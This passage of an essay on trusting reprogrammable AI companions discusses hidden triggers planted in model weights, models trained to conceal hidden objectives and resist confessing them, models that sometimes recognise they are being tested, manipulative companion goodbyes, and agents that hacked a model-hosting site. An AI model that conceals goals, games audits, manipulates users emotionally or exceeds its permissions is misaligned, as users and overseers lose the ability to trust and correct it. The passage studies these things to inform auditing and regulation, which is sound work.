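Programmers have since found a partial defence. In David Wheeler's method, a programmer translates the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source again, and checks whether the output matches the suspect compiler exactly. Apple also helps by publishing its compiled software, which lets researchers examine the code its servers actually run.

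A companion's weights are in some ways harder to check than Thompson's machine code, because no readable source ever set out what they do. Someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it, such as a phrase that makes it recommend a certain lender. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. A model with such a trigger can still have a valid signature, an entry in the public log and a valid proof for every reply.

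Moshe Tennenholtz described the ideal case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Tennenholtz instead has each player submit a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. One such program is

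if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone.

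Mara's position resembles this game. She wants to confide only in a companion that will not exploit her, and a provider that could show her a loyal program might win more customers than one that could not. But the players in Tennenholtz's game can't swap their programs after the other side has read them, whereas a provider could. Attestation with a remembered hash could give Mara nearly the same protection, as long as her phone sends nothing to a version she hasn't accepted.

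Tennenholtz's program compares two texts without interpreting either. Comparing hashes is the same test and just as strict, since correcting one spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will, so harmless differences between them don't prevent cooperation. Mara can't use this method with a companion, because nobody can prove that a large language model will cooperate.

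A player who finds an exact copy of his own program also knows what it will do, because he wrote it. Mara can at best find out that tonight's companion is an exact copy of last year's, and she knows last year's only by how it seemed to treat her. A proof that nothing had changed in two years would make all 998 confidences that seem to have been kept evidence about the companion she has now, but it would not show that the companion or its provider had really kept them. The proof would still be valid if the provider had been secretly selling what she said from the start. Someone who first used ChatGPT during the flattering update of April 2025 could have received proof the next morning that they were still using the same flattering model.

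## What an independent audit can establish, and for how long

Proof that tonight's companion is the same model as last year's would be more useful to Mara if someone competent had examined that model. Such an examination is an audit if someone other than the provider does it against stated criteria. Unlike Mara, auditors can hold thousands of test conversations, study the numbers inside the model, and question the provider's staff about who decides what the companion recommends.

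An audit of conduct looks at what the companion says to test users. An audit of internals looks at how the model arrives at its replies. An audit of processes looks at the provider, including its contracts, staff and how it approves changes.

| Audit of | Access the auditor needs | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | An ordinary account, or better, a way to run thousands of conversations | The tested version seldom misbehaves in situations like the tested ones | Rare or targeted misconduct, and the reasons for any misconduct |
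| Internals | Weights and activations, and ideally the training data | The model shows no sign of certain dispositions, even ones its replies haven't yet displayed | Dispositions that the tools miss, and anything the provider adds around the model |
| Processes | Staff, contracts, change logs and the code that handles stored notes | The provider follows its own rules and has no obvious plan to exploit users | What the model does in spite of the rules |

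Suppose Mara's provider added one line to the system prompt telling the companion to recommend loans. An auditor who tested the companion's conduct could discover this if they thought to pose as a user with debts. An auditor who studied only the weights would find nothing, because the weights hadn't changed. An auditor who examined the provider's processes might find the contract with the lender before the companion had recommended any loans.

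### Six apps at the moment of goodbye

An auditor can test a companion's conduct with little help from the provider. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, a moment when a company that earns money from users' time has a reason to keep them talking. In each test, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran 200 tests per app, each with a new account or a fresh conversation, and two of them judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

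The rate of manipulative answers was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative answers suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, the companion begged the user to stay, hinted that it had something more to tell them or described grabbing their arm. Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative answers.

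To test whether such answers keep people talking, the researchers built a chatbot that used them. 1,161 adults talked with it for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People who received a neutral farewell sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told that the chatbot wanted to say "one more thing" sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped to explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who wrote again after a manipulative answer, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The participants had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so the figures may not hold for Mara, who might find it harder to leave or might have learned to ignore such answers.

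Flourish's clean result can be put into numbers. An app that manipulates users in a share x of goodbyes would pass all 200 tests with probability

(1 − x)^200,

which falls to 5% when x is about 1.5%. So Flourish very probably does this in fewer than 1.5% of goodbyes, as long as they resemble the tested ones. Mara's goodbyes don't. The test users had exchanged a few casual messages with a stranger, whereas hers follow two years of confidences. An audit that applied to her would need invented users with long histories and debts of their own.

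The researchers also conclude that some platforms actively exploit goodbyes. This goes beyond their data, because a model could have learned to resist goodbyes from fiction in its training data, and on Character.ai the users write the characters. Only an audit of the companies' processes could show whether anyone there wanted this behavior, or noticed it and chose not to change it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

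De Freitas and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but an auditor often doesn't. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others tested how auditors cope with this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever earns high scores from reward models, the programs that rate replies during training. They also gave it documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. The model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and further training taught it to conceal its objective. Four teams who knew none of this then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

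The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and they used interpretability tools, trick prompts and searches of the data. The team that failed could only talk to the model, which is all a companion's user can do.

One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat a search many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to disclose the behaviour. One of these behaviours, steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached to the model, would worry companion users.

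The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. It investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format, where its training not to confess may have less effect.

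Auditing was much harder when a model had learned its behaviour from example conversations and had also received the more effective training against confessing. The average success rate on these models across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations did worse overall than the best conversational ones. One activation tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

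The agent reliably found the attachment-seeking behaviour by chatting, since it appeared in ordinary replies. Targeted behaviour was harder to find. One model gave only favourable feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and the agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages as well, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the easier versions. A companion trained to sell loans to people with debts might likewise produce imaginary users who talk about their debts. An auditor could then discover a sales pitch aimed at a minority of users without having to guess who they were.

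A real audit might succeed more often than these rates suggest, because stronger agents would probably do better. It might also succeed less often, because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow, deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than ones that emerge during normal training. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a provider that received ten suspicions would have to work out which to believe. And because every model had a planted fault, the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

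The figures still give an idea of how much a clean report should reassure Mara. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her companion has a hidden fault, and that auditors find such faults with probability d and never raise false alarms. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is

0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9].

This is 4.5% if d is 58%, and 8.0% if d is 22.2%. Repeating the same audit would help less than one might hope, because the agent tended to miss the same things each time. In ordinary chat, it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but on one model it noticed hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

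### What a model leaves unsaid

A system may behave differently when it recognises a test. If a bad companion always recognised tests and behaved well in them, d would be zero, and a clean report should leave Mara as worried as before.

Auditors who examine a model's internals may be able to tell when it suspects it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which requires the descriptions to carry information about the activations but not to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes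 thought it was being tested without saying so. An auditor who learns this can give the affected results less weight or make the tests more realistic.

On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team judged that monitors which read activations are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, though they can catch problems that other monitoring misses (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team considers them urgent because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models.

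The same update describes the team's move away from its old goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025 (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). So an auditor can't certify a companion as loyal by examining its internal workings, but might find signs of trouble that no conversation would reveal.

### What only the provider's records can show

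Mara can't learn from tests of the model whether the provider is negotiating with a lender or whether its staff read her notes. An auditor could find out from contracts, access records and interviews if the company allowed it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. An auditor of Mara's app would need the same kind of access on a smaller scale, including to the targets that determine managers' bonuses. If managers earn more when users stay longer, they will probably soon be keeping the app's clinging goodbyes on purpose, even if those began by accident.

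An independent auditor might have been able to warn of the flattering version of GPT-4o, because the auditor could have noticed before its release that OpenAI had no test for flattery.

Good procedures don't guarantee a good model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Screening training data is a sensible precaution, and an auditor can confirm that a provider does it, but someone still has to test the resulting model.

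An audit of processes may also expose Mara's debts to a few more strangers if the auditor checks the provider's conduct by reading a sample of real conversations. The auditor can avoid this by testing with invented users or by using software that examines stored conversations and reports only totals.

### When approval lapses

An audit of conduct or internals describes one version during the days of testing. The figures on goodbyes date from 2025 at the latest, and any of the six apps may have improved or got worse since. If a provider silently replaced its companion every 60 days on average, as in the earlier illustration, and an auditor examined it once a year, the audited version would be running only about one day in six. With attestation, Mara's phone could at least detect when the audited version was no longer running.

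The strictest rule would cancel approval after any change. Even correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would then require a new audit, so providers would put off repairs that users need. Regulators of other products have tried to distinguish significant changes from minor ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a medical device manufacturer to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes and assess their benefits and risks. It should also explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and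 install the changes, including the results a new version must achieve. Any change outside the plan is still subject to the normal rule.

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements, and to pass another after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count. Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, unless the assessor renews them.

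The FDA's arrangement protects users more because the agency reads the plan first and can reject it. Under the AI Act, providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, so a provider could write a vague plan and later decide that the plan covered whatever it wanted to do.

Neither rule is likely to cover Mara's app. The FDA would normally regulate it only if its maker intended it to diagnose or treat an illness. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recognising people's emotions from their faces or voices, but not companionship. Other laws specifically address companion chatbots. An auditor could still borrow these two rules' idea of a plan approved in advance.

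### Which changes should trigger a new audit of Mara's companion

Mara relies on the companion to keep her secrets, give advice in her interest and let her leave when she wants. A change that could affect any of these should trigger a new audit, unless the auditor has already approved that kind of change and the tests for it.

| What changes | The auditor could approve in advance | Should trigger a new audit |
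|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Corrections of fact and spelling, or a small change of tone | Anything about money, secrecy, the user's family or saying goodbye |
| Weights | Further training on a specified kind of data, if the new version passes the auditor's tests | A different underlying model, or training that rewards time or money spent in the app |
| Memory | Storing less, or deleting it sooner | A new use for stored notes, or new people who can read them |
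| Filters and routing | Switching between models that the auditor has examined | Removing a filter, or sending messages to a model the auditor hasn't examined |
| What it can do | New games or voices | Sending email, spending money or contacting other people |
| The provider | Ordinary changes of staff | A new owner, or a new source of income such as commission on loans |

The last row goes beyond the American and European rules, which concern changes to the product. A provider that signs a contract with a lender has a motive to exploit Mara even before it changes any software. A new audit of processes at that point could help, whereas an auditor who waited for the system prompt to change might arrive after the companion had made its first recommendation. Changes that Mara makes herself, such as asking for a blunter manner, needn't trigger anything, because she knows about them.

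Small changes can also add up. Suppose the plan allows any update that raises the rate of manipulative goodbyes by no more than one percentage point over the previous version. Twenty such updates could take the rate from zero to 20% without a new audit. If the auditor instead compares each update with the last audited version, the rate can't exceed 1% without a new audit. The FDA similarly tells manufacturers, in its guidance on software changes, to compare a changed device with the one it last cleared. To be 95% sure that a new version's rate is below 1%, the auditor needs about 300 test goodbyes with no manipulative answers, which software can easily run.

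Emergencies need an exception. A provider that finds its companion encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves should repair it immediately and let the auditor examine the repair afterwards. Going back to a version that has already passed the audit should be the easiest change to make, since OpenAI undid the flattering update this way. The provider would still have to tell users, and the auditor would have to check that the old version didn't have a fault the new one was meant to fix.

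Approval should also expire. Even if nobody changes the companion, people find new ways to trick a model into revealing what it knows, and auditors get better tools for finding faults they missed. Mara's circumstances may also change, and the tests would then need to cover different situations.

### Who pays and chooses the auditor

Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, who then have a reason to please them. Esther Duflo and others measured the effect among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some of the factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.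 These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The same arrangement could work for companions. Providers would pay into a fund, a regulator or consumer organisation would pick the auditor, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating them would be easier than in Gujarat, because test conversations don't require a factory visit. But checking what happens to a user's secrets is harder than measuring smoke, and the second team would need the same access to the provider's contracts as the first.

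Refusing payment helps an auditor stay independent, but it may still depend on the company it audits. In the summer of 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover, and the company's own inquiry and planned remedies were out of scope. The three investigators had planned two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data. METR also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the cases it noted.

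METR published these terms, which let readers judge how much the findings could support. The return visits also show why a provider's willingness to cooperate matters. A company that wanted a favourable report could have left the gaps unfilled, and an auditor of a companion might not realise that the provider had withheld the conversations about loans.

The investigators also needed AI to read the evidence, because the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR repeatedly asked OpenAI to let it process more text per minute. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) discusses the resulting doubt about whether the AI's reports on the transcripts were accurate. A companion with a million users would produce far more text than any team could read. Its auditor should at least have people check a sample of the AI's findings, and should avoid relying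 on a model that the audited company supplies.

### What a published result can tell a user

Mara would learn very little from an "independently audited" badge in the app store. She would need to know which version the auditor examined and when, whether the audit covered the provider's contracts as well as the companion's replies, what access the provider refused, who chose and paid the auditor, and which changes would invalidate the result. Few users will read these details, but journalists and rival companies might, and a provider that expects them to has a reason to be careful.

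Even a full report can mislead if the provider chooses which reports to publish. If a companion with a serious fault has a 50% chance of passing any one audit, and the results are independent, a provider that commissions five has a

1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

chance of receiving at least one good report. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. Auditors of companions could register each audit in the same way, so that a missing report would be conspicuous.

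Auditors also have to decide how much to publish about their tests. Now that De Freitas and colleagues have described their test, a provider could train its companion to say goodbye graciously and change nothing else. This would be an improvement, but the test would no longer indicate how the companion treats users in general. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the criteria and results while keeping some test conversations secret and replacing them regularly.

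Bad audit results are usually more informative than good ones, because a good result is only as convincing as the auditor's search for problems. When the tested app answered 118 of 200 goodbyes manipulatively, there was little doubt that it had a problem. If Mara's app did badly, she would have a reason to stop confiding in it even if she knew little about the auditor's methods.

Suppose instead that last month an auditor whom the provider neither chose nor paid examined the companion's conduct, its internals and the provider's contracts, and found nothing wrong. If Mara's phone also confirmed that the same version was still running, she would have better evidence about tonight's companion than her two years of conversation could give her. But the provider could sign a contract with a lender tomorrow and install a new version the same evening.

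## Trusting those who can change the companion

Perhaps Mara should have been gathering evidence about the companion's provider rather than the companion. On a common view, anyone who trusts a reprogrammable companion is really trusting its provider, even without realising it.

### The argument step by step

1. When Mara confides in the companion, she counts on how it will behave later, since a secret she tells it tonight could still hurt her in a year.
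2. Its later behaviour will depend on the software, instructions and data it has then.
3. The provider can change all of these at will, before Mara could notice, and the companion cannot refuse.
4. If someone can change a thing's dispositions at will, its present dispositions are evidence of its later conduct only if there is reason to expect that person to leave them alone or to replace them with others as good.
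5. So Mara's trust in the companion is reasonable only if she has grounds for expecting this of the provider.

The fourth step is the lesson of Ruth's pills, and some numbers show how much it matters. Suppose Mara is 99% sure that the present version would keep her secrets for another year. She thinks there is an even chance that the provider is about to replace it, and gives a replacement an 80% chance of keeping them. Her secrets are then safe with probability

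0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895.

Complete certainty about the present version would add half a percentage point, while learning enough about the provider to raise the 80% to 90% would add five. The calculation also leaves out the danger that the provider could sell her stored notes without reprogramming the companion.

The argument shows where Mara's grounds for trust must come from, but not that she is trusting the provider. A patient who trusts a surgeon because the hospital checks its staff carefully is still trusting the surgeon.

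### Lange on the power to revise a relationship

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues that philosophers have asked too much about what AI companions are and too little about who controls them. A conversation with a companion involves three positions, those of the user, the AI and the provider, though it seems to involve only two parties. Only the user and the provider are agents, and the provider acts from outside the conversation. Mara trusts the companion, but the provider determines how it treats her.

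Lange compares this with Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath a balcony and supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Lange argues that telling Roxane would not have solved the problem, because she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and what she said to Christian would not be addressed to Cyrano. Similarly, Mara doesn't gain a friend at the company by finding out who writes the system prompt.

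Personal relationships come with norms, such as keeping commitments and making amends. Lange thinks these norms presuppose three conditions.

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-Control:** no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves in it.
- **Non-Substitutability:** no outsider can replace or remake one of the parties while the relationship formally continues.

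Companions fail all three. The provider sets their tone and limits, can change both overnight, and can replace the model while keeping the name and chat history. Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". The provider can change how the AI treats the user, who can't hold the provider accountable within the relationship.

Lange argues that a company wrongs users by designing a companion to invite the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping the power to revise it. The power alone isn't the wrong, since a novelist has as much over a character and wrongs nobody by using it. Lange begins from the principle that people who deliberately lead others to rely on them take on obligations. A financial adviser who has spent months drawing out a client's fears and family troubles can't escape those obligations by saying she never formally promised anything. If she was following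 her firm's script, the firm has the obligations, and a disclaimer in the contract doesn't cancel them.

He then supposes that the firm gives proper notice of changes and compensates clients fairly. He thinks the firm still does wrong if its service invites clients to expect lasting personal attention while the firm remains free to reassign the adviser. He calls the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is a weighty reason against such designs that other reasons can outweigh. This reason applies even to a provider that never releases a harmful update. It applies less strongly to general chatbots that people turn into companions themselves, though a provider that foresees and allows this takes on some of the same duties.

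Lange describes three effects on users. When a companion says it cares, nobody in the conversation has committed to caring. When a user reveals a secret, a party other than the one she told controls what happens to it. When an update hurts her, nobody in the conversation can answer for it. He argues that even withdrawing the update would be another use of the provider's power, not an apology.

Lange's conditions may be too strict. Ruth's friendship with Mara would fail Non-Control as soon as the stranger got hold of Ruth's pills, even if he only ever gave her sugar. It seems more natural to say that they are still friends but Mara should be careful. Lange is also asking whether the provider wrongs Mara, while she wants to know whether to confide in the companion. An app that posed as a plain diary and sold the entries would invite no friendship, but it would be worse for her than a warm companion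 whose provider left her secrets alone. If the provider did misuse her secrets, a court order against the company would help her more than an apology from the companion.

### Kind masters and fake friends

Philip Pettit's work on political freedom explains what might be wrong with the provider's position even if the provider never invited anyone's friendship. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a person is dominated when someone else can interfere in her choices at will. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because she is left alone only as long as the master stays kind. Lange accepts that the provider's power over the companion fits Pettit's description. He also cites a later article by Frank Lovett and Pettit, which argues that power remains arbitrary unless something adequately holds its owner to account, even if a contract authorises it, such as the one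 Mara accepted by clicking "I agree".

Unlike a slave, Mara can leave by deleting the app. That limits the provider's power over how she spends her evenings, but the provider may still have the private things she told the companion over two years.

Jacob Erickson worries about what the companion is already doing. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a condition in which people trust AI agents that seem supportive but pursue goals at odds with the users' own. It lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance as harms. The loan recommendation was covert advertising, and it could not have worked so well without two years of friendly conversation.

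A provider that sincerely wanted to help Mara would not be running a fake friend in Erickson's sense, but on Pettit's view it would still dominate her. Whether its sincerity or its power over her matters more depends on how far ahead she is looking. Tonight's advice depends mostly on the provider's present aims, but over ten years its aims and owner may change, so she would need something that restrains whoever is in charge.

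### Whether human friends are any different

Ruth faces outside pressure too. Her employer can tell her not to discuss certain things, her husband would like to know what she and Mara talk about, and a court could order her to testify. If trusting the companion means depending on its provider, perhaps trusting Ruth means depending on all of them.

Lange answers a similar objection about nannies. Parents can set a nanny's hours and duties and dismiss her, but they can't specify her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire someone else. Ruth's employer can't make her want to gossip either.

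This reply is good for character but weaker for secrets. A court can order Ruth to answer questions about Mara's debts without changing Ruth's character, so Mara's trust in her depends partly on the state. But Ruth would know about the order and could usually warn Mara, whereas a companion may be unable to detect or report a change to itself.

Control over a companion may also be divided. The app's owner may rent its model from another company, and both must obey the law. Whether this protects Mara depends on how they share control. Suppose each of three parties has an independent 10% chance of wanting a change that would harm her. If all three must agree, the chance of the change is

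0.1³ = 0.1%,

but if any one of them can make it alone, the chance is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Most companions are closer to the second arrangement, because changing a single layer can be enough to change the companion. If a model refuses to pose as a friend while selling loans, its maker has a veto, but only over instructions of that kind. So the argument's conclusion should be broadened to say that Mara needs grounds for trusting everyone who could change the companion without anyone else's agreement.

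### A companion at home

A user could try to become the only person who can change her companion. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open-weight model, write its persona and keep its notes on their own disk. Lange grants that his criticism would not apply to a companion whose workings the user controls, because no outsider could revise it.

Mara would still depend on whoever trained the weights, which could contain a hidden trigger, and on the security of a computer that her husband can reach. But no provider could read her notes, and no new owner could buy them. This is probably her best option for keeping secrets.

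A companion that she can reprogram herself is less good for advice. Someone who wants her money can no longer change it, but she can, and she would rather not hear bad news. If it kept urging her to tell her husband about the debts, she could delete the line that made it do so. A friend's advice is valuable partly because we can't edit our friends. And if the model began to encourage her despair, nobody else would notice or send a fix.

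### The sale of Character.AI

Most users will stay with a provider, and a provider's good intentions protect them only while the people who have those intentions remain in control. Character.AI is not a good example of a well-intentioned provider. Earlier in 2026, it settled lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). But its bankruptcy would have put its users in much the same position even if the people running it had had good intentions.

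Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it assured users that its privacy policy still protected their information and reminded them they could export their data or delete their accounts. If nobody made a suitable bid, it would close the platform. According to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026), state attorneys general pointed out that the policy included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

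Bankruptcy weakens the incentive that Hardin's account relies on, because a company that must now raise money for its creditors has less reason to care about years of future subscriptions. The court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offered Character.AI's assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, as far as the law allows.

Within two days of the filing, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. They warned that the company's limits on children's use were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They lost an early dispute about the bidding rules (Rijo, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, 2026), but persuaded the court to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman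 to advise it on any sale of user data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the lead bidder for the platform, was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI chose it. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. Under it, Character.AI's assurances about user consent and privacy would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitment to follow any privacy or safety rules afterwards. The deal also required a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent and placed no obligations on the buyer beyond those it had accepted.

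By then 42 attorneys general were objecting. Constantin reports that they argued the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The judge approved the lead bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

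Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts and characters. It also said that accounts of users under 18 would not transfer, and that the buyer was committed to maintaining its privacy and safety standards. The court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

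The states objected before the auction, and the final terms may be better than those of the November contract. The exclusion of children's accounts suggests that outside pressure can work. But by January, an adult who has used the app for years could be confiding in a company that did not exist in October. It may treat her well, but nothing she observed under the old owner is evidence that it will, and economists' models of traded reputations give some reason for caution. She can still delete her account before the sale closes, but she would lose the companion.

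### China's rules on emotional dependence

In China, the state changed what companion services could offer without a change of owners. The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued rules in April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. The rules ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that platforms must warn users against over-reliance and may not make "replacing social interaction" one of their aims.

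Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature on the day the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao withdrew its companion feature the same day but gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them. Doubao users had created over eight million characters by May 2024. Tencent also shut down companion services.

Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had confided in her Doubao companion for most of two years, nearly as long as Mara has in hers. She told Sixth Tone that she could understand the business and regulatory reasons but not how bluntly the company acted. Another user, Chen, had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a replacement on another platform, but it never felt the same.

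The rules address a real danger. According to Sixth Tone, Chen's chatting had become an addiction that kept her attached to the past. The rules also restrict manipulation of users' feelings, and Mara would want that protection against a companion that sells loans. But she would be unhappy if it meant losing the companion altogether.

Maoxiang survived, so the rules evidently didn't force every companion service out of business. Companies had some choice about how to comply, and a three-month grace period was kinder than none. But even a well-meaning provider can't honestly promise a user that her companion will always be there.

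### Ways to bind whoever is in control

Mara needs restraints that still work when the owner changes and that don't prevent anyone from repairing a dangerous companion. Lange proposes that a provider should not let its companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will honor what this implies. It should separate its commercial interests from its power over the companion through independent review of updates, compulsory notice and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. It should also either avoid implying continuity or support it, for example by letting users export their history and temporarily opt out of personality changes. He thinks such measures can reduce the problem but not remove it, and he leaves open how they would fit with existing regulation.

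The table compares these and other measures by who would enforce them, whether they would still apply after a sale, and what drawbacks they would have in an emergency.

| Measure | Who enforces it | After a sale | When a dangerous fault needs a quick fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of changes | A regulator, or users under their contract | Continues if a law requires it or the buyer takes over the contract | Harm continues during the notice period unless there is an exception |
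| Keeping old versions available | Users under their contract | The buyer may refuse to pay for it | The old version may be the faulty one |
| Preserving weights | The provider, or an outside archive | Secure only in an outside archive | No delay, since nobody is using the stored copy |
| User-held copies | The user | Unaffected | Nobody else can repair them |
| A duty of loyalty | Courts or a licensing body | Continues if the law imposes it on whoever holds the confidences | Little delay, since loyalty calls for the repair |
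| Shared approval of changes | An independent body, with help from the user's phone | Lasts until the buyer persuades users to install an app without the check | Delay until the other body agrees |
| California's and New York's companion laws | Injured users in California, the attorney general in New York | Apply to the new operator too | No delay, since they don't restrict repairs |

**Advance notice** lets Mara stop confiding before a new version arrives, but it doesn't take back what she has already said. It would protect her better if she also had a right to have her notes deleted before the update. Requiring notice can also delay urgent repairs. If a companion encourages self-harm in one conversation in 100,000, and a million people each have one conversation an evening, it will do so on average ten times a day, or 300 times during a 30-day notice period.

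Old versions of a companion are expensive to keep running, especially when few people use them. If the servers for one version have a fixed cost of $20,000 a month, that is $2 per user with 10,000 users but $40 with 500. Luka and OpenAI both brought back old versions after users complained, though OpenAI did so only temporarily. A provider that rents its model can't promise even a temporary return unless the supplier agrees.

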